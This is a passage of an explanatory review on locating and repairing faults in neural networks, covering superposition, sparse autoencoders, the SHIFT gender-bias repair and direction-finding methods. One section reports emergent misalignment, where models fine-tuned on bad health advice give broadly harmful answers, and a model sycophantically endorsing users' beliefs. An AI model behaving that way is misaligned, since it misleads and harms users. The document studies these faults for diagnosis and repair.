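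A set of neurons can identify a feature even if no single neuron in it can. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* gives the hypothetical example of one neuron that represents a cat ear, a car wheel and a clock face, and another that represents a dog nose, a dumbbell and a car wheel. Neither neuron alone can show that a picture contains a wheel, but if both are active, it probably does.

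Identifying the set of neurons doesn't make it safe to ablate. If wheels cause the failures and a repair ablates both neurons, the network also loses part of what it used to recognize ears, clocks, noses and dumbbells. In the three-feature example, the set is the whole layer, so ablating it removes all three features.

In a larger network, the set can leave out most of a layer, but the sets for different features may overlap heavily. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) identified the 30% of neurons in GPT-2, an early language model, that were most active for each class of text in five datasets. In IMDB, where the two classes are positive and negative film reviews, the sets overlapped by more than 60%. Two random sets of that size would overlap by about 30%. Some of the excess is unsurprising, since both classes are film reviews, and strong activity doesn't prove that a neuron matters to the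 output. Still, a tool that attributed errors on negative reviews to the most active neurons would mostly pick neurons that are also among the most active on positive ones.

A more selective repair could act only when the two wheel neurons are active together, leaving the responses to clocks and noses intact. But this repair would depend on a weighted sum of activations, which is a measurement along a direction. In the three-feature layer, for example, blaming neurons 1 and 2 in the proportions −1/2 and −√3/2 is the same as blaming the direction w_3.

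A more modest way to blame a set of neurons is to treat it as the place to search for a repair, as SHARPEN does. This seems a reasonable defence of the method, but it gives up the claim that those neurons are what is wrong with the network.

### When superposition is expected

Elhage and colleagues trained their simplest toy networks to squeeze a list of features x into a shorter vector h and then rebuild it:

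h = Wx and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The columns of W are the feature directions. Each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. Some features were more important than others, meaning that training penalized errors on them more heavily.

With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network stored depended on how often they were present. If they were always present, the network stored the two most important features in a dimension each and dropped the other three. If each was present on 20% of inputs, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 10%, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. Networks without the final ReLU never stored more features than they had dimensions, however rare the features were.

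Shi and colleagues work out the trade-off for two features in one dimension. The network stores them in opposite directions, so that h = f_1 − f_2, and reads them as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If each feature is either 0 or 1, both readouts are correct unless both features are present, in which case h is zero and both readouts are wrong. If each feature is present independently with probability p, the expected squared error is 2p². Storing only feature 1 and always reading feature 2 as absent gives an error of p. For features present on a tenth of inputs, the error is 0.02 when they share the dimension and 0.1 when one is dropped. Sharing gives the lower error only when p is below 1/2, or below 1/3 if the network outputs the dropped feature's average value instead of zero.

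Superposition should occur when features are sparse and outnumber the dimensions. If features are dense, the network does better to drop the less important ones, and if there are enough dimensions for all of them, features don't need to share dimensions.

Importance matters as well. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) treats a layer's dimensions as a budget and calculates how much of it each feature gets. The capacity of feature i is

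C_i = ‖w_i‖⁴ / Σ_j (w_i·w_j)²

where the sum includes feature i itself. It is 1 for a feature whose direction is perpendicular to all the others, and the capacities can't add up to more than the number of dimensions. In the three-feature example each feature has a capacity of 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4), or two-thirds of a dimension, and together they use up both.

In the toy model that the paper analyses, the most important features each get a whole dimension, the least important get none, and those in between can share. Shi and colleagues explain that features can share only if their kurtosis, a measure of how much of the variation comes from rare large values, is above 3, the value for a normal distribution. If a feature is present with probability p, and is equally likely to be 1 or −1 when present and is 0 otherwise, its kurtosis is 1/p. This is above 3 when the feature is present on fewer than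 a third of inputs. The threshold depends on the model's quadratic activations and error measure, so it isn't a general law.

None of this shows how features line up with neurons, because the vector h in these networks has no nonlinearity of its own and so no privileged basis. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained other networks with a ReLU on the hidden layer, using ten features and five neurons. The table shows how the neurons became mixed as the features became rarer.

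| How often each feature is present | Neurons with one feature | Mixed neurons | What the mixed neurons store |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 5 | 0 | – |
| 20–50% | 3 | 2 | 3 features |
| 15% | 2 | 3 | 5 features |
| 12% | 1 | 4 | 6 features |
| 5–8% | 0 | 5 | 8 features |
| 4% or less | 0 | 5 | all 10 features |

In the last row, every feature corresponds to a pair of neurons. Five neurons form exactly ten pairs, so each feature has its own pair but shares both neurons with other features. Blaming a pair would identify the right feature in such a network, but silencing that pair would also affect six of the other nine features, because each of those six uses one of its neurons.

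These results are partly encouraging for people who blame neurons. Clean and mixed neurons can coexist, and when they do, the clean ones tend to represent the most important features. But the features that share neurons are the rare ones, and the mistakes left in a well-trained network probably involve rare things more often than common ones.

The toy networks are also poor guides to exact numbers. Elhage and colleagues trained 1,000 networks for each setting in the table and kept the best, so a typical network may be messier. They point out that the hidden ReLU only makes this task harder, and that it is unclear how much carries over to real models.

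### "Social security" in a language model

Gurnee and colleagues found what they believed was the first example of superposition among the neurons of a real language model. They studied seven models from the Pythia family, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. These models read "social security" as two tokens, although the phrase means something quite different from its parts. The early layers therefore have to recognize many more phrases than they have neurons.

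The researchers used sparse probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a feature from the activations of only a few neurons. For each of 21 compound words, such as "social security", they looked for neurons that respond to it and tested them against phrases that share only one of its words, such as "social media". Many single neurons seemed to distinguish the compound word from these phrases almost perfectly.

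But when the models ran on a much wider collection of text, the same neurons were active for a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven" (presumably the start of "Covenant").

Gurnee and colleagues show three neurons in the same layer that are each active for "social security" and mostly inactive for phrases that contain only one of its words. Each is also active for other text, sometimes more strongly than for "social security". But the sum of their activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens in the data. Apart from this phrase, the three neurons apparently respond to little in common, as in the example of the two neurons that both respond to wheels.

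Two-token phrases like these suit superposition well because only one can end at any given token, so their features are never active at the same time. The three-feature example works without error under the same condition.

The episode shows how a narrow test set could mislead fault localization. If a model mishandled "social security" and somebody tested it only on phrases that contain "social" or "security", each of the three neurons would get a high suspiciousness score and look like a detector for the failing phrase.

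A probe shows that a feature can be read from certain neurons, but not that the model itself reads it from them. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that a feature may need several neurons even without superposition. A model might represent "living female soccer player" by combining three neurons that each respond to only one part of the description. That explanation is less plausible for "social security", because the neurons involved respond to so many unrelated phrases.

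A neuron can also seem to represent more unrelated concepts than it does. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examines neurons that respond to a word in all its senses, such as "bank" for both a river bank and a savings bank. These neurons encode the form of the word, so the paper argues that they shouldn't count as evidence of superposition. Ablating them had very little effect on how the model processed the word's different senses. This doesn't account for the compound-word neurons, since "prime factors" and "International Coven" have no word in common.

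Gurnee and colleagues also found neurons in Pythia, mostly in the middle layers, that seem to respond to a single general property of a text, such as being in French or being written in the programming language Go. Ablating one French neuron in the smallest model increased the loss, the measure of the model's prediction error, by an average of 8% on French text and barely changed it on other text. In the largest model, ablating one neuron increased the loss on French text by only 0.2%. A fault in how the smallest model handles French might well be attributable to a single neuron. Gurnee and colleagues caution that it is extremely difficult to prove that a neuron has only one function, because it might also respond to something too rare to appear in any sample.

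### Mixed neurons with room to spare

A small network that Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) analysed in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* suggests that enlarging a layer might not stop its neurons from mixing features. A shortage of neurons may therefore not be the only cause of mixing.

The network has 16 inputs that are either true or false, a hidden layer of 16 ReLU neurons and one output. The inputs form eight pairs, and the correct output is "true" if both members of at least one pair are true. A single neuron can detect the pair x_3 and x_11 by computing ReLU(x_3 + x_11 − 1), which is 1 if both are true and 0 otherwise. Eight neurons, one for each pair, would therefore have been enough.

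Training on 30,000 examples led somewhere else. Each pair acts through several neurons, and the groups overlap:

| Pair | Neurons that detect it |
|---|---|
| x_3 and x_11 | 0, 4, 6, 10, 12, 15 |
| x_9 and x_13 | 0, 6, 8, 14 |
| x_5 and x_12 | 6, 8, 9, 10, 15 |

Neuron 4 responds to four of the eight pairs. It also responds when x_3 and x_4 are both true, although they belong to different pairs and should not count. The network tolerates this error because x_3 and x_4 share only two of these neurons, compared with six for x_3 and x_11, and because another neuron, with a negative outgoing weight, helps cancel the false signal.

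Blaming sets of neurons is also a problem in this network because the sets overlap. Suppose the answer for x_3 and x_11 were wrong and somebody ablated all six neurons that detect the pair. The pair x_9 and x_13 would lose two of its four neurons, and the pair x_5 and x_12 would lose three of its five.

Adler and colleagues believe this happens because there are many more ways to do the task with overlapping groups than with one neuron per pair, so training, which improves the weights in small steps, is more likely to reach an overlapping solution and get stuck there. They present this as a hypothesis that still needs evidence. Shi and colleagues describe a related result by Lecomte and colleagues, who studied simplified networks with at least as many neurons as features. In these networks, the random initial weights can tie several features to the same neuron, and noise or a penalty that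 favours sparse activations can keep them there.

Mixing that occurs without a shortage of neurons is a problem for blaming neurons, but not necessarily for blaming directions. In the earlier example of two perpendicular feature directions turned 45 degrees from the neuron axes, ablating either neuron halves the readout of both features, whereas projecting out one feature's direction leaves the other feature unchanged.

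## The case for blaming feature directions

People who blame feature directions agree that a network computes with neurons, but they don't expect its faults to correspond to individual neurons. If a classifier goes wrong because it relies on gender, they want to find and remove whatever represents gender, however many neurons that involves.

In the equation h = Σ f_i w_i, gender is a single term, so a repair could in principle remove it and leave the others unchanged, as in the three-feature example. But nobody knows a real network's feature directions beforehand. Researchers can train a dictionary on unlabelled activations and search it for the feature responsible for the fault. Or they can guess which property is responsible, collect examples with and without it, and calculate a direction from those.

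### From a dictionary to a repair

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, describe SHIFT, a method that uses dictionary features to correct a classifier built on a language model. It has five steps:

1. Decompose the model's activations with SAEs and keep the error terms.
2. Estimate how much each dictionary feature contributes to the classifier's answers.
3. Inspect the features that contribute most and decide whether the task should depend on them.
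4. Ablate the ones it shouldn't depend on.
5. If necessary, retrain the classifier with those features still ablated.

Marks and colleagues used Pythia-70M, one of the models from the "social security" study. They trained separate SAEs for each layer's residual stream, MLP output and attention block output. The attention block is the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. The SAEs' error terms account for 1 to 15% of the variance in the activations.

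Ablating hundreds of thousands of features one at a time would take too long, so Marks and colleagues estimate the effect of each ablation from a derivative:

effect of removing feature i ≈ −f_i · ∂m/∂f_i

Here f_i is the strength of dictionary feature i, and m is a number that describes the behaviour, such as the log-probability of the correct label. If a feature has strength 2 and each unit of it raises m by 0.3, removing it should lower m by about 0.6. One backward pass through the model gives the derivatives for many features. The estimate assumes that m changes linearly with the feature's strength, which is a poor assumption in the earliest layers, so the researchers average the derivative over ten points between the feature's actual strength and zero.

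Calculating a suspiciousness score requires failed tests, but SHIFT works without them because it searches for the features the classifier uses to get its training examples right. A person then decides which of those features the classifier ought not to use. SHIFT can therefore find a fault before the classifier has made any mistakes, provided that the person recognises the fault.

### A classifier that learned gender instead of profession

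Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies. They trained a classifier on top of Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. Gender predicted the label perfectly in this training set, so the classifier had no basis for learning profession rather than gender. They then tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

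The circuit consisted of the 67 features with the largest estimated effects. For each one, the researchers looked at the passages of ordinary text that activated it most and the tokens whose probabilities changed most when they ablated it. They judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession, including features that promote words associated with women in biographies of women, and set all 55 to zero.

The table shows the results on the balanced set, in percent. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, with "professor" counting as male and "nurse" as female. A classifier that ignores gender should score about 50 there. The last column shows the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

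| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 neurons ablated, chosen with labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| 55 dictionary features ablated, chosen with labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| Trained on the balanced set | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

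The original classifier had mostly learned gender. It was right 99% of the time on male professors and female nurses, but its average accuracy on male nurses and female professors was only 24.5% (50 plus the profession score minus the gender score, since the four groups are the same size). SHIFT raises the 24.5% figure to 84.5%. Retraining helps further, even though gender still predicts profession in the training set, presumably because the classifier can no longer use the main gender features.

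Concept bottleneck probing is an earlier method in which the classifier sees only how closely a biography matches each concept on a list. It did better than the original classifier but worse than SHIFT. People with balanced labels don't need any of these methods, as the last row shows. SHIFT is useful for people without them, for instance because each class's examples came from a different source.

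Marks and colleagues also tried the procedure with neurons. Hardly any of the neurons made sense to them, so they couldn't judge which were irrelevant and gave up on that version. Instead they used the balanced set's gender labels, which SHIFT doesn't use, to pick the 55 neurons that contributed most to predicting gender. After they ablated these neurons, the classifier was still wrong about most members of the worst group.

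This is the best-known experimental result in favour of blaming directions, but the comparison isn't quite fair to neurons. Fifty-five neurons may be too few. In a separate experiment on subject-verb agreement, Marks and colleagues needed fewer than 100 nodes (dictionary features and error terms) to explain most of the model's behaviour, but about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. In the original comparison, they also set neurons to their average values but dictionary features to zero, and they report no retraining for the neuron version. Their "neurons" include coordinates that no nonlinearity acts on individually, and researchers dispute whether the result holds for neurons in the strict sense.

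Choosing dictionary features with the same labels gave almost the same overall accuracy as human judgement, which is a good sign that people chose well. The worst-group figure of 62.9% is hard to reconcile with the rest of its row, though taken at face value it would suggest that people did better than the labels. The other two numbers imply an average of 84.2% on male nurses and female professors, so even if one of these groups scored 100%, the other couldn't be below 68.4%.

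All 55 features were working correctly. A language model needs a feature that promotes words associated with women when the text is a biography of a woman. The fault was that the classifier used it to guess a profession. Ablating the feature is harmless here because the classifier is only used to predict professions, but the same ablation in a chatbot could make it use the wrong pronouns.

### Features missing from the dictionary

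SHIFT can only remove features that the dictionary contains. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, point out that even very large dictionaries miss rare features. One had features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods but none for smaller things such as coffee shops. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens might need a dictionary with a billion features. This makes faults that involve rare things harder to find.

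Muhamed and colleagues propose specialized SAEs. They start with a few examples of a subject, retrieve similar passages from a large body of text, and continue training an ordinary SAE on the activations those passages produce. For Bias in Bios, five biographies were enough to retrieve 8 million tokens of related text.

Using the specialized SAEs in SHIFT raised the worst group's accuracy from 76.0% to 88.5%, and profession accuracy from 88.5% to 90.2%. Retraining the classifier removed most of the advantage, leaving the worst group's accuracy at 89.5% with the specialized SAEs and 89.0% without them. The worst group's 88.5% before retraining also looks slightly too high, because the other figures in its row imply an average of 86.8% for male nurses and female professors, and the worst group's accuracy can't exceed that average.

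It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from specialization. Muhamed and colleagues describe using gender labels rather than human judgement to choose the features, trying between 1 and 200 of them. Yet their table row for ordinary SAEs is identical to the one Marks and colleagues obtained by human judgement. Their row for neurons also matches the earlier one, although they describe trying up to 200 neurons, so it doesn't show whether 55 neurons were too few.

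A harsher test supports their point better. They cut the ordinary dictionaries to an eighth of their size, leaving many features missing, and accuracy on the worst group fell to 48.6%. Retraining the classifier raised it only to 57.1%. Specializing the small dictionaries raised it to 78.8% without retraining and 88.5% with it. When the dictionary has no feature for the fault, SHIFT leaves much of the fault in place, and the list of features would not show that one is missing.

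### Diagnosing misaligned answers

Pythia-70M is a very small model, and researchers introduced its fault on purpose. Since 2025, others have used dictionary features to study faults in much larger models, including emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad example, such as wrong health advice, starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. OpenAI used an SAE to study this in GPT-4o and found what it calls a misaligned persona feature. Researchers in a fellowship programme at Anthropic worked on the same idea at about the same time, and *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025) describes features in Llama and Qwen models that became stronger in misaligned versions.

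The work on GPT-4o compared the model before and after the bad fine-tuning and selected the dictionary features whose activity had changed most. It then tested them by steering, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations while the model writes. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, see two weaknesses in this approach. The features that change most may not be the ones that cause the behaviour, and the comparison requires a second, well-behaved version of the model. SHARPEN's comparison for backdoors has the same requirement.

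Their alternative needs only the faulty model. They give it a prompt that sometimes produces a bad answer and sometimes a good one, and collect one of each. For every dictionary feature, with direction d_i, they calculate

δ_i = −(g·d_i)((a − ā)·d_i)

at each token of the prompt. Here a is the activation vector at that token, ā the average activation over many prompts, and g the gradient of the answer's log-loss, which is low when the model finds the answer likely. The score estimates how much less likely the answer would become if the activation along d_i were merely average. Suppose the activation along d_i is 0.5 above average and each unit of it lowers the loss by 2. Then δ_i is 1. If the activation is exactly average, δ_i is zero, however strongly the direction could affect the answer.

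They average the score over the tokens of the prompt, subtract the good answer's score from the bad answer's, and average the differences over all the pairs. Both answers follow the same prompt, so the activation a is the same for each and only the gradients differ. A direction with a high score is therefore already active in the prompt and makes the bad answer more likely relative to the good one. The gradient alone finds directions that could produce the answer, and multiplying by the activation narrows these down to directions that probably did. Gu and colleagues made a similar distinction for neurons, separating those that cause a failure from those that can fix it.

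Dupre la Tour and Mossing tried the method on two faults:

- A model fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information had become broadly misaligned. They used 35 pairs of answers.
- Another model sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. They used 148 pairs.

In each case they took the 100 features with the highest scores and steered with each one, either suppressing it in the faulty model or adding it to a well-behaved one. GPT-5 graded the answers. For comparison, they also steered with the 100 features whose activity differed most between the two models. Fewer of those changed the behaviour, and the average change was smaller.

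Adding one feature to a well-behaved model increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%, in both cases more than any other feature they tried. They call it the "provocative" feature because steering with it produces aggressive and extreme language. Two faults that look so different are unlikely to share a top feature by accident, so this is some evidence that a dictionary can reveal a common cause.

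The steering result doesn't show that suppressing the feature would be a good repair, because Dupre la Tour and Mossing measured the unwanted behaviour, not what else steering does to the model. In ordinary web text, the feature activates most on political arguments about policy and government, and responding to those is not a fault. So a feature with a single meaning can still have both harmful and useful effects, just as the neuron that correctly detects the bar of a 7 can also cause mistakes on 1s. The score also depends on the whole projection of a onto d_i, which includes interference from any other features whose directions overlap with d_i.

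Some faults may also be the loss of a feature. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examines the features in GPT-4o that became weaker after fine-tuning on bad advice. Several relate to a helpful assistant persona, and steering linked them causally to good behaviour. A search for suspiciously active units would miss such a fault, and ablation couldn't repair it.

### Directions from labelled examples

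Somebody who already suspects a particular property can find a direction for it without a dictionary. The simplest method is the difference of means. One collects inputs that have the property and inputs that don't, averages the activations of each group, and subtracts one average from the other:

w = mean(h with the property) − mean(h without it)

If features add up as the equation h = Σ f_i w_i assumes, this equals

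w = Σ (difference in the average of f_i) · w_i

When the two groups differ only in the property of interest, every other term vanishes and w points along that property's direction. When they also differ in something else, w mixes the two. The difference of means between male professors and female nurses contains both gender and profession, and more biographies of the same kind wouldn't separate them. The method needs male nurses or female professors, which the training set in the SHIFT experiment lacked.

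Shi and colleagues describe how Makelov and colleagues used averages of this kind to build a whole dictionary for one task in GPT-2 small, in which the model has to work out which of two people is receiving something. Earlier research had established which properties mattered for the task. The dictionary passed three causal tests: its reconstructions preserved the behaviour, removing its contribution destroyed the behaviour, and editing two of its items reproduced the effect of changing the input. SAEs trained on general text did worse on all three, although they received less tuning. The method can't detect a property that makes a feature strongly positive half of the time and equally negative the other half, because the mean doesn't change.

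Another option is to train a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart by their activations. Its weights form a direction called a concept activation vector, a term from a 2018 paper by Been Kim and colleagues. To test whether a network is sensitive to the concept, one moves its activations slightly along the vector and measures how the output changes. Suppose a network that classifies chest X-rays seems to rely on a marker that one hospital puts in the corner of its images. An investigator could collect images with and without the marker, train the linear classifier, and check whether moving the activations along the vector makes the network more likely to diagnose pneumonia.

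The best direction for detecting a property can differ from the direction along which the network writes it. Suppose the network writes the property along (1, 0) and an unrelated feature along (1, 1)/√2. The dot product of h with (1, −1) measures the property without interference from the unrelated feature, because (1, −1) is perpendicular to (1, 1). But adding (1, −1) to the activations adds two units of the property and subtracts √2 units of the unrelated feature. The difference of means would give (1, 0), provided the unrelated feature is equally common in both groups. Jørgensen and Hansen make the same distinction for SAEs in *Steering LLMs?* (2026). They take a feature's direction from the decoder, which rebuilds the activations, because the encoder only has to detect the feature.

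Distributed alignment search (DAS) avoids this problem by training the direction on interventions. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, explain it with facts about cities. They run a language model on "Paris is in the continent of" and record the activation vector h, then run it on a sentence about Tokyo and record h′. DAS replaces part of h with the corresponding part of h′:

h_new = h + VVᵀ(h′ − h)

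The columns of V are k perpendicular vectors of length one. The product VVᵀ(h′ − h) is the part of the difference that lies along them, so everything perpendicular to them stays as it was for Paris. Training adjusts V, but not the model, until the model answers "Asia". A direction that merely correlates with continents won't pass, because swapping it has to change the answer. But optimization can often produce a desired answer in many ways. MINT could correct a token by editing almost any neuron, so a direction's success on its own training examples is weak evidence, and the test has to use new ones.

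### Changing one fact at a time

RAVEL tests whether a method can change one fact about something without changing the others. A repair for a factual error should do the same. If a model places a city in the wrong country, correcting the country shouldn't change the city's time zone.

Huang and colleagues tested each method on five kinds of entity, including cities, Nobel laureates and verbs, with at least four attributes each. The "Cause" score is how often swapping, for example, the supposed country feature between two cities changes the model's answer about the country. The "Isolation" score is how often the same swap leaves the answers about other attributes unchanged. The final score is the average of the two. The table shows results for Llama2-7B, in percent, on entities and on prompts that the methods hadn't seen in training.

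| What the method swaps | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Dictionary features | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Selected coordinates | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Directions found by DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Selected coordinates, also trained for isolation | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| Directions found by DAS, also trained for isolation | 60.1 | 65.6 |

With the same kind of training, directions scored 4 to 12 points higher than coordinates. Dictionary features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) scored lower than coordinates and slightly lower than a method that does nothing. Such a method would score about 50, because it would never change the target fact but would leave nearly all the others intact.

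But the SAE was at a disadvantage. The methods that swap coordinates and those based on DAS were trained on the answers the model should give after each swap. For the SAE, Huang and colleagues selected features with a linear classifier, which learned only which features go with which attribute. They also didn't keep the error term, so everything the SAE failed to reconstruct was lost. *SAEBench* (2025), a later set of tests for SAEs, uses a version of RAVEL in which the choice of SAE features to swap is learned through training.

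RAVEL also doesn't test neurons, although its introduction uses the word. The coordinates it tests belong to the residual stream, where the architecture doesn't single any out, so they might well be worse units than the hidden activations of an MLP block. The winning method, the best version of DAS, also used many directions rather than one. It reached high scores with about 4% of the vector's dimensions, or some 160 directions for one attribute.

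No method could reliably change some facts separately. A swap that changed a city's country usually changed its language too, and latitude and longitude also changed together. All five methods that trained on labels or on swaps had trouble with the same pairs, which suggests that the model is the source of the difficulty. If the model derives the language from the country, no direction will correct one without affecting the other. Huang and colleagues used only facts that the model got right, so their results show how well a method can exchange correct facts. Correcting wrong ones may be harder.

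### Dictionaries compared with labelled directions

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) made a larger comparison, using 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. It tested how well methods could detect a concept in the activations and change how strongly it appears in the output. Finding and repairing a fault would also require these two tasks. For each concept, a language model wrote 144 training examples, half with the concept and half without.

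The detection score is the probability that a passage with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. For steering, another language model rated whether the output included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall steering score runs from 0 to 2, and is zero if any of the three ratings is zero.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
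|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Dictionary feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Dictionary feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Asking a language model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The linear classifier and the difference of means detect concepts equally well, but the difference of means is more than twice as good for steering. One would expect this if the best direction for detecting a concept often differs from the direction along which the network writes it.

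The dictionary's poor detection score seems to come mainly from inaccurate descriptions of its features. Wu and colleagues took their 500 concepts from these automatically generated descriptions, so each concept came with a feature that was supposed to detect it. Choosing features by their performance on labelled examples raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917. Someone looking for a fault is therefore better off reading the passages that activate a feature, as Marks and colleagues did, than relying on a generated description. The high scores may also overstate how well every method detects concepts, since simply counting words scored 0.914.

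AxBench doesn't test neurons, so it can't show whether feature directions are better to blame than neurons are. Its steering test also involves strengthening a concept, whereas a repair usually involves weakening one. Prompting works best in AxBench, and telling a model to stop a faulty behavior is often worth trying. But this requires a model that follows instructions, and the classifier in the SHIFT experiment didn't take any.

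Jørgensen and Hansen argue that AxBench underrated dictionaries. They labelled features using posts from Stack Exchange, question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They gave a feature a tag if it was active on most posts with that tag and on few other posts. They then discarded features with little effect on the model's output, kept the 50 best matches, and tuned the steering strength for each one. Steering with these features worked almost as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that scored 0.615 on AxBench, but less well than prompting. So dictionaries contain some features that steer well, but because the study kept only the best matches, it doesn't show that a dictionary will have such a feature for any particular fault.

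### The price of naming the fault

Labelled examples give better directions than dictionaries on most of these tests, but someone has to know what to label. Marks and colleagues object that such methods make researchers "begin with the answer", and Wu and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation. An investigator who suspects gender bias can collect biographies of men and women and calculate a direction in an afternoon. This doesn't work if the investigator knows only that a hiring model turns down good applicants, because they don't know which examples to collect.

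Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, think that this explains the mixed record of SAEs. The disappointing results come from tasks in which the researcher specifies the concept, as in AxBench. They also cite Kantamneni and colleagues, who found that classifiers built on dictionary features did no better across 113 tasks than classifiers built on the original activations. Peng and colleagues find this unsurprising, since an imperfect reconstruction can't contain more information than the activations it came from. The encouraging results come from tasks in which the researcher is trying to discover the concept. In one, researchers searched data on which chatbot answers people prefer and found that people often preferred toxic ones.

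Finding an unexpected fault is a task of the second kind, while repairing a known fault is closer to the first, so the two approaches could work in sequence. An investigator might use a dictionary to find that the hiring model's rejections seem to go with gaps in employment. The investigator could then collect applications that differ only in such gaps, check whether the gaps change the decision, and calculate a better direction from these examples. The check matters because a second dictionary trained on the same activations may contain different features. Peng and colleagues point out that once the investigator has a set of labelled applications, it no longer matters if the original dictionary feature was unreliable.

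SHIFT discovers features and then ablates them directly, so the SAEs have to keep running alongside the model unless someone can write the edit into the weights. People don't have to name the fault in advance, but they do have to recognise it when they see it. That was easy with gender and nursing, but it would be harder with a model that predicts disease from blood tests, where a strange-looking feature might be a spurious cue or a real symptom that nobody has noticed before. And because people judge the features one at a time, they could approve every one and still miss a fault that arises only when two of them occur together.

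## The case that some faults belong to no single unit

Both sides so far expect a fault to lie in a neuron or a feature direction that somebody can find, score and change. A third group argues that some faults lie in the relations between parts that each work correctly.

### Two features at once

The layer that stores three features in two neurons works without error as long as only one feature is active. Now suppose features 1 and 3 are both active with strength 1. The activations are

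h = w_1 + w_3 = (1/2, −√3/2)

and the next layer reads feature 1 as

w_1·h = 1 + w_1·w_3 = 1 − 1/2 = 1/2

Feature 3 also reads 1/2. If the next layer acts on a feature only when its readout is above 0.6, it misses both.

The error comes from the overlap between the two feature directions, w_1·w_3 = −1/2, which is a property of the pair. No single neuron or feature is wrong, because each neuron has the activation that h = Σ f_i w_i gives it, and both features are present and can be read correctly when active alone.

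A suspiciousness score for single units can't show this. On a test set with 30 inputs for each feature alone and 10 inputs that have features 1 and 3 together, the network would fail only on those 10. As before, a unit counts as active if its absolute value is above 0.4.

| Unit | Active on failed tests (of 10) | Active on passed tests (of 90) | Ochiai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 10 | 90 | 0.32 |
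| Neuron 2 | 10 | 60 | 0.38 |
| Readout of feature 1 | 10 | 30 | 0.50 |
| Readout of feature 3 | 10 | 30 | 0.50 |
| Readouts of features 1 and 3 together | 10 | 0 | 1.00 |

The readouts score better than the neurons, but only the combination matches the failures exactly. Acting on one readout can even appear to work. Projecting out w_3 raises feature 1's readout from 1/2 to 3/4, above the cut-off, so a test that checks only feature 1 now passes even though the network has lost feature 3 altogether.

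A real repair would have to change an angle, a threshold or the width of the layer:

- **The angle.** If w_1 and w_3 were perpendicular, they wouldn't interfere. But the best remaining place for w_2 is then 135 degrees from each of them, and its overlap with both goes from −0.5 to −0.71. Features 1 and 2 together would read only 0.29 each. For any three directions of length one in a plane, the squares of the three overlaps add up to at least 3/4, and the original triangle already achieves that minimum. Turning the directions can move the interference to pairs that seldom occur, but it can't remove it.
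- **The threshold.** Lowering the cut-off from 0.6 to 0.4 lets the next layer detect both features. It also makes the layer respond to a single feature of strength 0.5, which it used to ignore. If all three features are active, h is zero and no threshold helps.
- **The width.** A third neuron makes room for three perpendicular directions, but the weights around the layer have to change to use it.

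A new unit could fix the failures, but it would be a patch, not the part that went wrong. Features 1 and 3 together produce the vector −w_2, so someone who blames directions could argue that the pair has a direction too. A unit that measures h along −w_2, with a threshold of 3/4, would be active on exactly the failed tests and could add the missing 1/2 to both readouts. A layer with 1,000 features has 499,500 pairs, and each might need its own unit.

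### Attacks that add up interference

Sparse features rarely collide on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can make them collide on purpose. An adversarial example is an input with a change so small that a person would still give the same answer, while the network gives a different one. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, describe how interference could produce such errors. If feature i overlaps with a target feature by ε_i, and the attacker raises feature i by δ_i, the target's readout changes by

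Σ δ_i ε_i

An attacker can shift the target feature's readout by 0.5 by raising a hundred other features by only 0.05 each, if each overlaps with the target by 0.1. Networks normally suppress this interference by adding a negative constant before the ReLU, but training adjusts that constant to ordinary inputs, on which the contributions from other features seldom all have the same sign.

The idea goes back to Elhage and colleagues, who attacked their toy networks with small changes to the input. The networks' vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. The researchers hesitated to say how much this matters in practice, since some good explanations of adversarial examples don't involve superposition.

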